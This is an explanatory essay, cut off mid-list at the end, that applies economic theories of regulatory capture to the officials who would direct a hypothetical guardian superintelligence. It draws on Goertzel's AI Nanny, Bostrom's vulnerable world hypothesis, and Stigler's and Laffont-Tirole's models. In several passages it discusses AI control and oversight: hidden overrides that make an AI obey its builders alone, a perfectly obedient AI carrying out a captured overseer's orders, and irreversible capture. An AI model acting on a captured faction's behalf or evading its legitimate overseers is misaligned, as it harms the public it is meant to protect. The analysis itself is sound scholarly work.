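# Regulatory capture and the overseers of a guardian superintelligence

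## What is a guardian superintelligence, and what would capture of its overseers be?

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, whose task is to protect humanity from existential risks, meaning events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin the survivors' future. Its proponents worry mostly about technological threats, such as engineered pandemics, weapons that any student could assemble, and a hostile AI. They doubt that governments could keep up with these dangers. If a guardian stayed under human direction, its overseers would be the officials with the authority to instruct it, correct it, or tell it how to interpret its task.

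Economists and political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when an outside interest, most often an industry, repeatedly steers a public body away from the public interest and toward its own. They have looked for it in the agencies that regulate railways, airlines, broadcasting and drugs. The overseers of a guardian superintelligence would do a regulator's work for the whole world, and outside groups might gradually win them over too. Few writers have addressed this possibility directly. Claims about captured overseers are inferred from evidence about captured agencies, and some of that evidence is thin.

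### The AI Nanny and the guardian AI

An early and unusually specific version of the idea comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. He wanted to buy time before the Singularity, the point at which machines improve their own intelligence so quickly that humans can no longer follow or steer events. His nanny would be only mildly superhuman, about as far above people as people are above apes. He gave it roughly these features:

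- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical
- control of a very large force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings
- a strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
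- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do the rest
- a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance
- a duty to keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it is misreading its goals

This list includes no officials. The last two items let humans direct the nanny, but both leave a good deal open. Someone, or the nanny itself, has to judge what a majority would think of a plan they have never heard of, and which humans are thoughtful enough to deserve a hearing. Whoever made those judgments would have a role close to an overseer's, whatever their title.

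Goertzel meant the arrangement to be temporary. He wrote that a nanny looks after children and then leaves, and he admitted that the figure of 200 years was arbitrary. But he allowed that people might launch the nanny again if the hard problems were still unsolved when its term ended. The journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), includes designs that would hold off the Singularity forever.

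The name "guardian AI" belongs to a more ambitious proposal from 2024, for a superintelligence with a standing instruction to predict and eliminate every existential risk in advance, without a single failure. The proposal requires AI alignment, the technical work of making an AI act on human intentions and values. It also requires AI governance, which here means an international institution with authority above national law that can represent humanity when it appoints the guardian and gives it orders. The institution need not be a world government, though its powers would be hard to tell from those of one, and it would direct the most capable mind in existence. The guardian would have no set end date, and it would hold every other mind, human or artificial, below a fixed ceiling of intelligence so that no rival could arise.

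The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest statement of the worry behind both proposals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, and humanity has no way to put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that an atomic bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, states have no reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between them, and human motives vary so widely that a few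 people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is pushing the world in this direction and points to the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's own remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He thinks it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could contain a considerable share of the cases in which mass destruction becomes easy. Even for a reader who accepts the hypothesis, the case for a superhuman guardian requires the further premise that human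 institutions would be too slow or too clumsy for the job. Goertzel considers this premise likely, and the guardian AI proposal calls the task biologically impossible for humans.

### From humanity to the overseers to the guardian

Economists call a party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and may have aims of its own. Democratic government consists largely of such relationships. Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. The political scientist Kaare Strøm analyses parliamentary government in these terms in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*.

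A guardian would add a link at the bottom of the chain. Humanity, acting through governments or some world body, would delegate to the overseers, who would delegate to the guardian. Writers on AI have mainly studied this last link. An essay from the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, sets out Bostrom's distinction between two problems in building a superintelligence. In the first, sponsors have to make sure that the engineers they hire serve the sponsors' interests. In the second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, humans have to make sure that the AI serves theirs. The essay calls the first "nothing too unusual" and treats the second as the hard one. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, uses agency law and economic theory to identify three sources of trouble with AI agents: they may know things their users do not, they act with discretion, and their loyalty is uncertain.

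All three problems also arise between the public and the overseers. Overseers would know far more than the public about what the guardian sees and does. They would need discretion, because nobody can list every future danger in a founding charter. An interest group would try to win their loyalty. Solving the control problem would not prevent this, because a perfectly obedient guardian would carry out a captured overseer's order as faithfully as an honest one's.

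Neither proposal says what the overseers would decide, but some of their work follows from the guardian's task. They might decide which technologies count as dangerous, and therefore which research the guardian stops. They might grant exemptions, perhaps to a hospital that needs a restricted organism or an army that says it needs one. They might also decide whose laboratories and homes the guardian monitors, and how much of that surveillance any human may look at. If the guardian enforced a limit on intelligence, they might set that limit.

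Each of these decisions would make some people richer or more powerful. If two companies design medicines with different methods, and the overseers classify one method as an existential risk, the company that uses the other loses its only competitor and can raise its prices. Economists call the extra income a rent, which is income that a group receives because a rule or decision favours it, beyond what it would earn otherwise. An interest group here means any firm, industry, state, movement or profession that gains from particular decisions of a public body. A state would gain a great deal if its weapons programme escaped the guardian's attention, and so would a religious or political movement if it got the guardian to treat its opponents' research as a threat.

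Capture of the overseers matters only as far as the guardian obeys them. If its builders fix its goals at launch and it takes no instructions afterwards, an interest group gains nothing by courting officials later and would have to influence the design instead. Nobody could correct such a guardian, either. Goertzel imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody spotted a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny was switched on, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his only answer was "Oops." At the other extreme, if a guardian follows every order from its overseers, anyone who influences them also influences the guardian. Goertzel's nanny falls between these extremes, since it listens to thoughtful humans but resists acts that a strong majority would oppose. How much a captured overseer could do with it would depend on how well that resistance held.

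### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often use "capture" to mean corruption, influence of any sort, or simply regulation that failed. They define it more strictly as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. This can happen when a law is written or when it is applied. They refer to industry for convenience and accept that other interests, such as labour unions or activists, can also capture regulation.

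To support a charge of capture, a critic needs an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. The critic must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the interest group's. The critic must also show that the group intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss point out that accusers very often skip this last step. They concede that their demanding standard may lead them to miss some real cases.

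The public interest is the term in the definition that is hard to pin down. Carpenter has since suggested, in the online magazine ProMarket, that one can look for it in statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For a guardian, the obvious counterpart would be its founding charter. That works tolerably well unless an interest group influenced the people who drafted the charter. Overseers who then followed the text exactly would be serving the group, and comparing their decisions with the text would reveal nothing wrong.

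Capture can add rules or weaken them. The early theorists, above all the economist George Stigler, focused on industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A guardian's overseers could face both kinds of pressure, from groups that want a rival's technology banned or their own exempted.

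Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it wholesale. Suppose a guardian does prevent extinction, but a small clique steers everything else it does. Compared with having no guardian in a vulnerable world, this would correctly be called weak capture, however rich the clique became and however badly everyone else lived. Because the public would be worse off without the guardian, it could not sensibly threaten to switch the guardian off, though abolition is one of the few threats it can make against an ordinary agency.

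An overseer who takes one bribe to approve a single laboratory has committed a crime but has not been captured, because capture is a repeated redirection of policy. A group can also capture an official without paying anything, for instance by threatening legal or political retaliation. Honest error is not capture either. If the overseers ban a harmless technology because their scientists misjudged it, the makers of an older substitute may profit greatly without having captured anyone. Carpenter and Moss stress that an industry may benefit from a rule through coincidence, mistakes or bureaucratic drift, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry.

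Lobbying is harder to classify. A company that gives the overseers sound evidence that its product is safe is trying to influence them, and the public may benefit if it succeeds. Its lobbying becomes capture when it repeatedly pulls decisions away from the public interest. Whatever definition of capture people use, they will sometimes disagree about whether lobbying has become capture, because they disagree about what the public interest is.

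Capture differs from a sudden seizure of power because it leaves the overseers in office, with their powers and charter intact, and works through them. Goertzel saw two ways of installing his nanny: unusually close cooperation among the most powerful governments, or one party's decision to create it without consulting anyone else. He also considered the suspicion that the builders would hide an override that made the nanny obey them alone. In both the unilateral launch and the secret override, someone bypasses the overseers or never appoints any. Goertzel's answer to the override was partly that builders suspected of hiding one would risk being kidnapped and tortured for the password, and partly that an open, international and democratic process would make the trick less likely. The second answer is more useful, but it requires trusting the process and the people who run it, which are what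 an interest group would try to capture.

Interest groups can influence officials through the revolving door, which is the movement of people, in either direction, between a public body and the interests it oversees. A cooling-off period is meant to limit this by barring former officials, for a time after they leave office, from working for those interests or lobbying on their behalf. Information capture means steering officials by controlling or flooding the information they depend on. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and relationships, without any bargain. An arrangement is collusion-proof if an official gains more by reporting the truth than by hiding it for an interest group.

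Irreversible capture, finally, is capture that no later election, court, scandal or reform can undo. Bostrom mentions it briefly when discussing world government. He writes that if "a sufficiently pernicious ideology or special interest group" captured such a government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative and find that it worked better. He adds that a world government might drift from the public interest more easily than a national one because it is further from the people it governs. He was writing about human institutions, and a regime with an obedient guardian would have a much stronger means of preventing people from trying alternatives.

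## Why would a small interest group win against the public?

The economic theory of capture tries to explain how ten companies could get their way against the rest of the world, even though they would lose a straight vote. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gave the theory its best-known form. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and that industries buy with votes, money and other help. His central thesis was that, as a rule, industries acquire their own regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. Political scientists and historians had already described agencies that served the firms they regulated, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit Stigler with the economic reasoning that those accounts mostly lacked.

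### Four favours from the state

Stigler began with the power to coerce, which a government has and even the richest firm lacks. A government can collect taxes and tell people and firms what to do without their consent. An industry can use this power to raise its profits in four main ways.

The most obvious favor an industry can seek from the government is a subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, even when they carried no mail. But an industry strong enough to get money usually asks for something else, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He reckoned that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new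 refinery.

Industries therefore prefer to control the entry of new rivals, and Stigler proposed that every industry or occupation with enough political power will seek to do so. In interstate trucking, his most striking case, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, even though freight volume grew immensely and federal regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

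An industry may also want the state to suppress substitutes for its product and encourage complements, which are products people use alongside it. For butter producers, margarine is a substitute and bread is a complement. Finally, firms may want the state to fix prices. When there are many firms, each has a reason to undercut the rest, so a private price agreement fails unless somebody can punish the firms that break it.

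A guardian's overseers could grant some version of all four. The last column of this table is inference, since no such overseers exist.

| Favour | Stigler's example | What the overseers might order |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Air mail payments to airlines | The guardian gives one company its discoveries free of charge |
| Control of entry | Certificates for trucking firms | The guardian bans a rival technology, or allows restricted research only to those already doing it |
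| Action on substitutes and complements | Margarine and bread | The guardian treats a competing type of medicine as dangerous, or makes every laboratory buy one firm's sensors |
| Price-fixing | A ban on paying interest on some bank deposits | The guardian limits the output of a restricted material and catches anyone who exceeds the limit |

A ban on a rival technology would be the hardest of these to recognise as a favour, because banning dangerous technologies is the guardian's job.

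Stigler thought some industries would never seek the state's help because it could not enforce what they wanted. Nobody can easily restrict the supply of domestic servants, and a bus company cannot stop neighbours from sharing a car. A guardian with the worldwide surveillance that Goertzel imagined could find an unlicensed laboratory or a secret discount, so more groups would have something to gain from its overseers than from any existing agency.

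### Why the losers stay uninformed

People who never travel have no part in a traveller's choice between the train and the plane, but a decision to subsidise railways or airlines binds everybody. Stigler pointed out that a public vote on every such decision would be hugely expensive, so voters hire representatives and give them wide discretion. To supervise those representatives properly, a voter would have to study hundreds of policies that barely affect him, for the sake of one vote among millions. Most people sensibly don't, and if a policy harms each of them only slightly, discovering the harm and fighting it isn't worth the effort.

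A representative knows that if he refuses ten large industries their favours, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging. Most of the people he has saved from oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards will not notice, and Stigler argued that nobody can win or keep office on their support alone.

A large group whose members know their interests still has to organise. In Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who studied under Stigler, explains that Stigler took this part of the argument from Mancur Olson. Olson observed in 1965 that people who share an interest are tempted to free ride, letting others pay to pursue it, since they will enjoy the result either way. A member acting alone has reason to fund a joint campaign only if their own share of the gain exceeds the whole cost. Small groups with large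 stakes meet this condition far more often than large groups with small ones. Stigler wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he presented the claim that more concentrated industries can invest more in a campaign as a plausible conjecture.

Suppose the overseers exempt ten firms from one of the guardian's restrictions, and each firm gains $10 billion a year. If that $100 billion comes equally from 8 billion people through higher prices, each person loses $12.50 a year. If a campaign to keep the exemption costs $1 billion a year, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still be $9 billion better off. The public could match that spending if each person gave 12.5 cents, far less than the $12.50 each would save if the exemption ended. But no single person's 12.5 cents would change the result, and people who gave nothing would benefit just as much from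 a victory. Even reading about the exemption for an hour would take time that many people value at more than $12.50.

Governments could change this calculation. A state of 1.4 billion people would lose $17.5 billion a year, which is more than any of the firms gains, and it already has a treasury and diplomats. But its ministers would not personally receive the $17.5 billion, and the ten firms could lobby them as well.

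The example counts only money, but an exemption from a guardian's rules might also be dangerous. Suppose it adds a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, which most people would call a scandal, but each person's own risk rises by only one in a million. Someone who would pay $10 a year to avoid that risk now has $22.50 at stake, and may still not find it worthwhile to investigate.

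Stigler acknowledged that voters would do better if information were easier to get or if their votes were more likely to matter. A guardian could tell everyone in one sentence what an exemption costs and who profits from it, if the overseers let it publish. But it could not make one person's protest count for more among 8 billion people.

### Trucks, railways and licences

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, mostly on short journeys, and the railways tried to hold them back through state regulation. The railways' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

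For the 48 states of the time, he asked whether three things predicted the limit:

- the number of trucks on farms for every 1,000 agricultural workers, because powerful farmers would insist on using heavy trucks
- the average length of a railway freight haul, because railways with long hauls had less to fear from trucks
- the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface, because the public would worry less about damage to good roads

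He ran the calculation separately for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks. All the estimates had the sign he expected. Where the average railway haul was 100 miles longer, the weight limit tended to be about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and about 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. The three variables together accounted for half of the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

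Stigler wrote that all three variables were statistically significant, but his table contradicts this. A t-value compares an estimate with its margin of error, and researchers usually look for about 2 or more. In the calculation for six-wheel trucks, the t-values were 2.01 for farm trucks, 2.97 for railway hauls and only 1.15 for road quality. The error does limited damage to the theory, because road quality stood for the public's concern about its highways and the railway variable met the threshold in both calculations.

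Carrigan and Coglianese report a more serious objection from Carpenter. States with long railway hauls may have been states where few people lived, so goods had to travel further and a heavy truck on an empty road endangered fewer people. A legislature that cared only about the public might then have chosen the same limits as one that served the railways.

In his second test, Stigler looked at occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. He expected states to license an occupation sooner where it had more members and where more of them lived in large cities, since city dwellers can organise more easily. Across 11 occupations, nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he admitted that the results were not robust. They also fit a rival explanation, that states introduced licences first where customers most needed protection.

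So the theory rested more on its logic than on these tests. The legal scholar Richard Posner took roughly this view in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974). He called the economists' version of capture the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

### Why the winners do not take everything

Stigler noticed that industries rarely got exactly what they wanted. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. Peltzman (1976) generalized such observations in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*.

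Peltzman imagines an official who wants the largest possible majority, *M*:

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Suppose an official transfers money to a favoured group of voters from everyone else. Each member gains an equal share of the transfer, after subtracting what the group spends on organising and on calming its opponents. As that share grows, members become more likely to support the official, but each extra dollar adds less support than the last. As the burden on the other voters grows, they become more likely to oppose him, and each extra dollar adds more opposition than the last. The official therefore increases the transfer until one more dollar would lose him as much support as it wins. If the losers find it hard to turn their losses into opposition, he does best to burden many people and favour few.

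When the favour takes the form of a higher price, Peltzman's condition becomes:

(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (profit added by a small price rise) = (support lost through that price rise)

At the price a monopolist would choose, a slightly higher price adds nothing to profit, so the left side is zero. As long as customers object at all, the right side is above zero. The official can therefore gain support by cutting the price a little, which costs the industry almost nothing, and the industry ends up earning less than a monopoly would. Peltzman also found that the official often brings part of the losing group into the winning coalition. The ten exempt firms might have to settle for an exemption worth $60 billion, or share the exemption with hospitals and universities that would otherwise complain.

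An industry would get the full monopoly price only if higher prices provoked no further opposition. Overseers who never faced an election might meet almost no such opposition. But they would also have no use for campaign money, so the firms would have to offer them something else, such as a well-paid job later.

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) considers groups that press the government from different sides. The outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much influence additional pressure brings, how many people belong to each group, and how large the deadweight cost is, meaning the value a policy destroys rather than transfers. When deadweight cost rises, the group receiving the favour presses less hard and those who pay for it press harder.

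Suppose the exemption still brings the ten firms $100 billion but costs everyone else $160 billion, because better products disappear from the market. Each person now loses $20 instead of $12.50, so the public has more reason to oppose the exemption, while the firms gain no more from it than before. Similarly, when a policy creates value, its supporters gain more than its opponents lose, which gives them an advantage in the political contest. Becker therefore thought one theory could explain both governments that correct market failures and governments that favour the powerful.

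Becker's result is encouraging for a guardian, up to a point. A ban on research that would have cured a common disease is enormously wasteful and ought to provoke fierce resistance, but only if somebody knows that the cure would have worked. If the guardian stopped the research early, patients would never find out what they had lost and would have no reason to pressure anyone.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

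Few agencies seem to fit Stigler's theory as well as the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938. Five presidential appointees decided where each airline could fly and what it could charge. According to the Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation*, the existing airlines supported the new board, and one executive told Congress that he wanted protection from "destructive competition". When Stigler wrote in 1971, the board had still not admitted a single new trunk line, or major long-distance carrier. Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* adds that the board rarely approved new routes, forbade discount fares, and allowed just enough new service to keep complaints down.

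Cato and Reason are libertarian publishers that favour deregulation, so fares are a better check. The board had no authority over flights within a single state. Susan Dudley, a former White House regulatory official, writes in Lancieri and colleagues' collection that flights between states cost much more per passenger mile than those unregulated flights. That difference would be expected if the board was protecting the airlines, but it does not settle whether the airlines caused the policy or only benefited from it, which matters under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

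The later deregulation of the airlines is hard to explain with Stigler's theory, which implies that the industry should have been able to keep its regulation. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on what airline regulation cost consumers. Economists became the board's chairman and vice-chairman and began to relax its rules in 1977 and 1978. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the board. In *Revisionism Revised?*, Levine (1981) argued that economists needed to re-examine their theories of regulation because of such episodes.

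Peltzman's answer draws on his own time in government. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's economic advisers and sat on a committee that wanted more competition in rail and road freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and the shippers who stood to gain did little. Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned everyone involved. He explained that most of the 435 members had some truckers and a union branch in their districts, and that a reform bill would force them into a very difficult vote. The plan went no further. As president a few years later, Ford told his advisers to make the same reform their highest priority, and within five years of that order every item on the committee's list was law.

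Peltzman thinks that circumstances had changed more than the man had. Inflation had made falling prices valuable to politicians, and Congress was losing billions of dollars on bankrupt railways. He concludes that the status quo has great political force until it becomes too expensive to keep. This is a reasonable account of how the freight lobby lost, and it probably applies to the airlines too. But it explains the event only in hindsight, and Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

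Deregulation did not end the large airlines' advantages. A former deregulator wrote in The American Prospect (1992) that World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20 per cent less than American or United. World Airways disappeared, while the other two used their national route networks and selective price cuts to move towards dominance. Even so, Congress could close the board once the public had tired of its cost, but the overseers of a permanent guardian might never face closure.

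### The public-interest critics and the Chicago replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, rejects Stigler's "as a rule" outright. His essay for Lancieri and colleagues lists rules adopted despite opposition from the affected industries. One requires a rear-view camera in every new car, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year, and another limits greenhouse gases from power stations. Sunstein, who was one of the officials involved, says they adopted such rules because they thought the benefits justified the costs. His testimony deserves some weight, but he accepts that sincere officials can still depend on an industry for what they believe.

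In reply, Peltzman concedes that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did the labour laws of the 1930s and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s. Once an agency exists, however, the industry usually plays a prominent role in what it does. Even a useful rule may help large firms against small ones. In an essay that the economics blog Conversable Economist summarises, Peltzman notes that established drug companies can afford the required safety tests far more easily than small innovators can.

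On this view, frightened voters and governments, rather than companies, would probably create the guardian. Firms would get involved later, when the overseers began to list banned technologies and exemptions. Dudley cites the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that bootleggers in the American South quietly supported laws against Sunday liquor sales, while Baptists campaigned for the same laws in public. Similarly, a company that wanted a rival's technology banned might be able to rely on people who sincerely feared that technology to argue for the ban in public.

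The public also wins some of these fights. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, another contributor to the collection, finds that industry loses far more often than Stigler supposed, frequently to farmers, workers or civil rights groups. He suggests that popular pressure overwhelms an industry on high-profile questions, and that industry does better on small changes that few people notice. A decision to permit a new bioweapon would presumably provoke that kind of pressure, but few people might notice how an annex to the guardian's instructions defines a "restricted organism".

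Andrei Shleifer, an economist at Harvard, thinks that capture is probably the most important cause of bad regulation but that people blame it for too much. Ideology, ignorance and badly designed incentives also produce foolish rules. His example is the American drug regulator, which paused a Covid-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clots in seven million doses. He argues that the agency would have suffered for a few more deaths from clots but not for thousands of extra infections. A guardian's overseers would have a similar incentive. Everyone would blame them for a catastrophe and hardly anyone for a medicine that never existed, so they might ban too much even without an interest group's encouragement.

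Shleifer also believes that regulation is usually an efficient answer to market failures that courts handle badly. Diana and Michael Thomas defend Stigler on this point in *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* (2022). They argue that bias and subversion can affect both courts and regulators, and that the better choice depends on how a particular institution works, including whether it faces competition. A single guardian with a single board of overseers would have no competitors.

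Carpenter objected to how Stigler detected capture. In 1975 Stigler wrote that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. By that rule, if older firms gain from a policy, it was meant to help them. Carpenter showed with a mathematical model that an impartial regulator's decisions will still favour older firms year after year, because it has more data about them and so trusts them more. He and his colleagues found that this model matched the behaviour of the American drug regulator much better than Stigler's theory did.

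Honest overseers of a guardian would probably do the same. They would know far more about a technology that people had used safely for thirty years than about one invented last month, so they would restrict the new one first, even if nobody lobbied them.

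## How can an interest group sway an official?

Stigler and Peltzman explained why a few firms would fight harder than the public over a decision. They said much less about how a firm gets an official to go along, especially one who never stands for election. Later economists treated this mainly as a problem of secrets. Officials learn things about an industry that the public does not know, and the industry often wants them to keep quiet.

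Suppose a company wants to sell a desktop machine that prints DNA, and one of the guardian's overseers must decide whether it is too dangerous to permit. The guardian tests the machine and sends her a report that no other human sees unless she releases it. If the report shows that a buyer could print a lethal virus, the company would gain a great deal from her announcing that the tests had found nothing.

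### A bargain over a hidden fact

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes organisations with three levels, in which a supervisor watches an agent and reports to a principal. In a factory, the foreman supervises the worker for the owner. A government likewise supervises a regulated firm for voters, and Tirole noted that a dissertation adviser supervises a doctoral student for the economics profession.

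In his main example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. If the engineer earns the same salary whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie unless the worker can secretly reward him. If the worker can, the two gain by reporting fewer faults and sharing whatever penalty the worker avoids. In this extreme case the owner learns nothing and would do better not to employ the engineer.

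Tirole found some support in the French sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of the state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting office. Managers there found it very hard to learn from foremen what was going on, because the foremen mostly took their workers' side. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added a different bargain, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. Under such a bargain, the overseer of the DNA printer might never order the test.

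*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) applies the three levels to regulation. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor, and a monopoly firm is the agent. Congress can see the firm's costs but can't tell whether high costs come from poor technology or from managers who make little effort. The agency sometimes finds proof of how good the technology is, and it can hide that proof but can't forge it.

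The firm's cost for each unit it produces is *β* − *e*. Here *β* stands for its technology, and *e* for the effort its managers make to save money. *β* is either low or high, and the gap between the two is Δ*β*. Effort is unpleasant, and *ψ*(*e*) measures how unpleasant. A firm with good technology can pass for one with bad technology by matching its costs, and it needs Δ*β* less effort to do so. If Congress cannot tell which kind of firm it faces, it has to leave the efficient one a rent equal to the effort that this pretence would save:

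Φ(*e*) = *ψ*(*e*) − *ψ*(*e* − Δ*β*)

In this formula, *e* is the effort that Congress asks of an inefficient firm. If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, Congress can take away the whole rent, so Φ(*e*) is what the agency's silence is worth to the firm.

Buying silence is wasteful, however. Both sides risk prosecution, and an official would usually rather have the money than the expensive dinners that stand in for it. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ_f dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. Let *s*₁ be the agency's income when it reports proof that the firm is efficient, and *s*₀ its income when it reports nothing. An agency that hides its proof gives up *s*₁ − *s*₀. The firm will not find it worthwhile to make up that loss if

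(1 + λ_f)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ Φ(*e*)

This is the collusion-proof condition. Congress has no wish to pay more than it must, so it sets *s*₀ at the lowest salary for which anyone would take the job, *s*\*, and the condition becomes

*s*₁ = *s*\* + Φ(*e*) / (1 + λ_f)

Suppose silence about the DNA printer is worth $100 to the company, and each dollar that the overseer receives costs the company an extra 25 cents. The company can then offer her at most $80, because 80 × 1.25 = 100. For her to turn that down, she must earn at least $80 more for releasing the guardian's report than for hiding it.

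A government can lower that figure by making secret payments harder. If strict policing forced the company to spend five dollars for every dollar she received, a reward of 20 would be enough. But much more money could be at stake with a guardian. In the earlier example, an exemption from the guardian's rules brought each of ten firms $10 billion a year. If a firm had to spend $1.25 for every dollar the overseer received, an honest overseer would need a reward of $8 billion to match what that firm could offer to secure one year's profit. A government is unlikely to pay that much, and few people would trust an official who accepted it.

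### Why institutions shrink the stake

Congress can instead make silence less valuable. With Δ*β* = 10 and *ψ*(*e*) = *e*²/2, asking an inefficient firm for an effort of 15 puts a rent of 112.5 − 12.5 = 100 at stake. If Congress asks for only 10, the rent is 50 − 0 = 50, and the reward for honesty falls from 80 to 40. But an inefficient firm then does less to cut its costs, and its customers pay more.

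Laffont and Tirole concluded that institutions generally respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. In their model, Congress moves toward contracts that reimburse a firm's costs, and it gives the agency less discretion over prices and pollution. Actual bribes would then be rare, only the "tip of the iceberg", and most of the harm would come from the clumsy rules meant to prevent them. Tirole had earlier offered a similar explanation of why large organisations rely on impersonal rules instead of their middle managers' judgment.

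In a world with a guardian, governments could shrink the company's stake in the DNA printer by capping its profit, buying the patent, or letting it sell only a few machines in the first year. Each measure would weaken the reason to bribe the overseer, but also the reason to invent a better machine. In Laffont and Tirole's treatment of firms that the public can do without, Congress may prefer the more drastic step of closing any firm with high costs. The efficient firm then has no rent to protect, and the agency has no discretion to sell. By the same reasoning, a rule that banned every doubtful technology would leave overseers with nothing to offer an interest group, though people would lose many useful inventions.

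Laffont and Tirole also found that the group willing to pay the most does not always have the most influence. An official in their model can only hide information, so a group can influence her only if it benefits from Congress not knowing something. In their example, a factory pollutes as it produces. When Congress does not know how good the factory's technology is, it offers a contract under which an inefficient factory produces less than it would if Congress knew. Local environmentalists like this result, so they may pay the agency to hide what it knows. Customers want more output, which they get when Congress is informed, so they have no reason to pay the agency to hide anything.

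As long as the public cannot do without the factory, the factory's rent rises as the environmentalists become better organised. Two groups that seem to be opponents can therefore make regulation worse together, whereas Becker had hoped that competing pressures would limit waste.

The maker of the DNA printer might bribe an official to bury a report that the machine is dangerous, and a rival that sells older equipment might bribe one to bury a report that it is safe. Hospitals that only want to know whether the printer is safe would have no reason to bribe anyone.

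In their model, Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself serves the public, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". For this model to apply to a guardian, whoever pays its overseers would have to be harder to capture than the overseers are, but the same companies could lobby both. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the firm and the official will keep their secret agreement, although no court would enforce it and either of them could cheat.

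### Bribes and promised jobs

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, asked when an official should believe a firm's promise. Their model fits the DNA printer closely, because the government has to decide whether to permit a product that may be unsafe. It announces at the start which reports will lead to permission. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The government offers the agency's expert a bonus, which may be zero, for reporting a danger.
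2. The expert examines the product. If it is unsafe he finds evidence, which he can sometimes hide at a cost to himself.
3. He reports, and the government permits or forbids the product.
4. He leaves the agency, and the firm decides whether to offer him a job and how much to pay.

A new expert then takes his place, and the same firm returns with another product.

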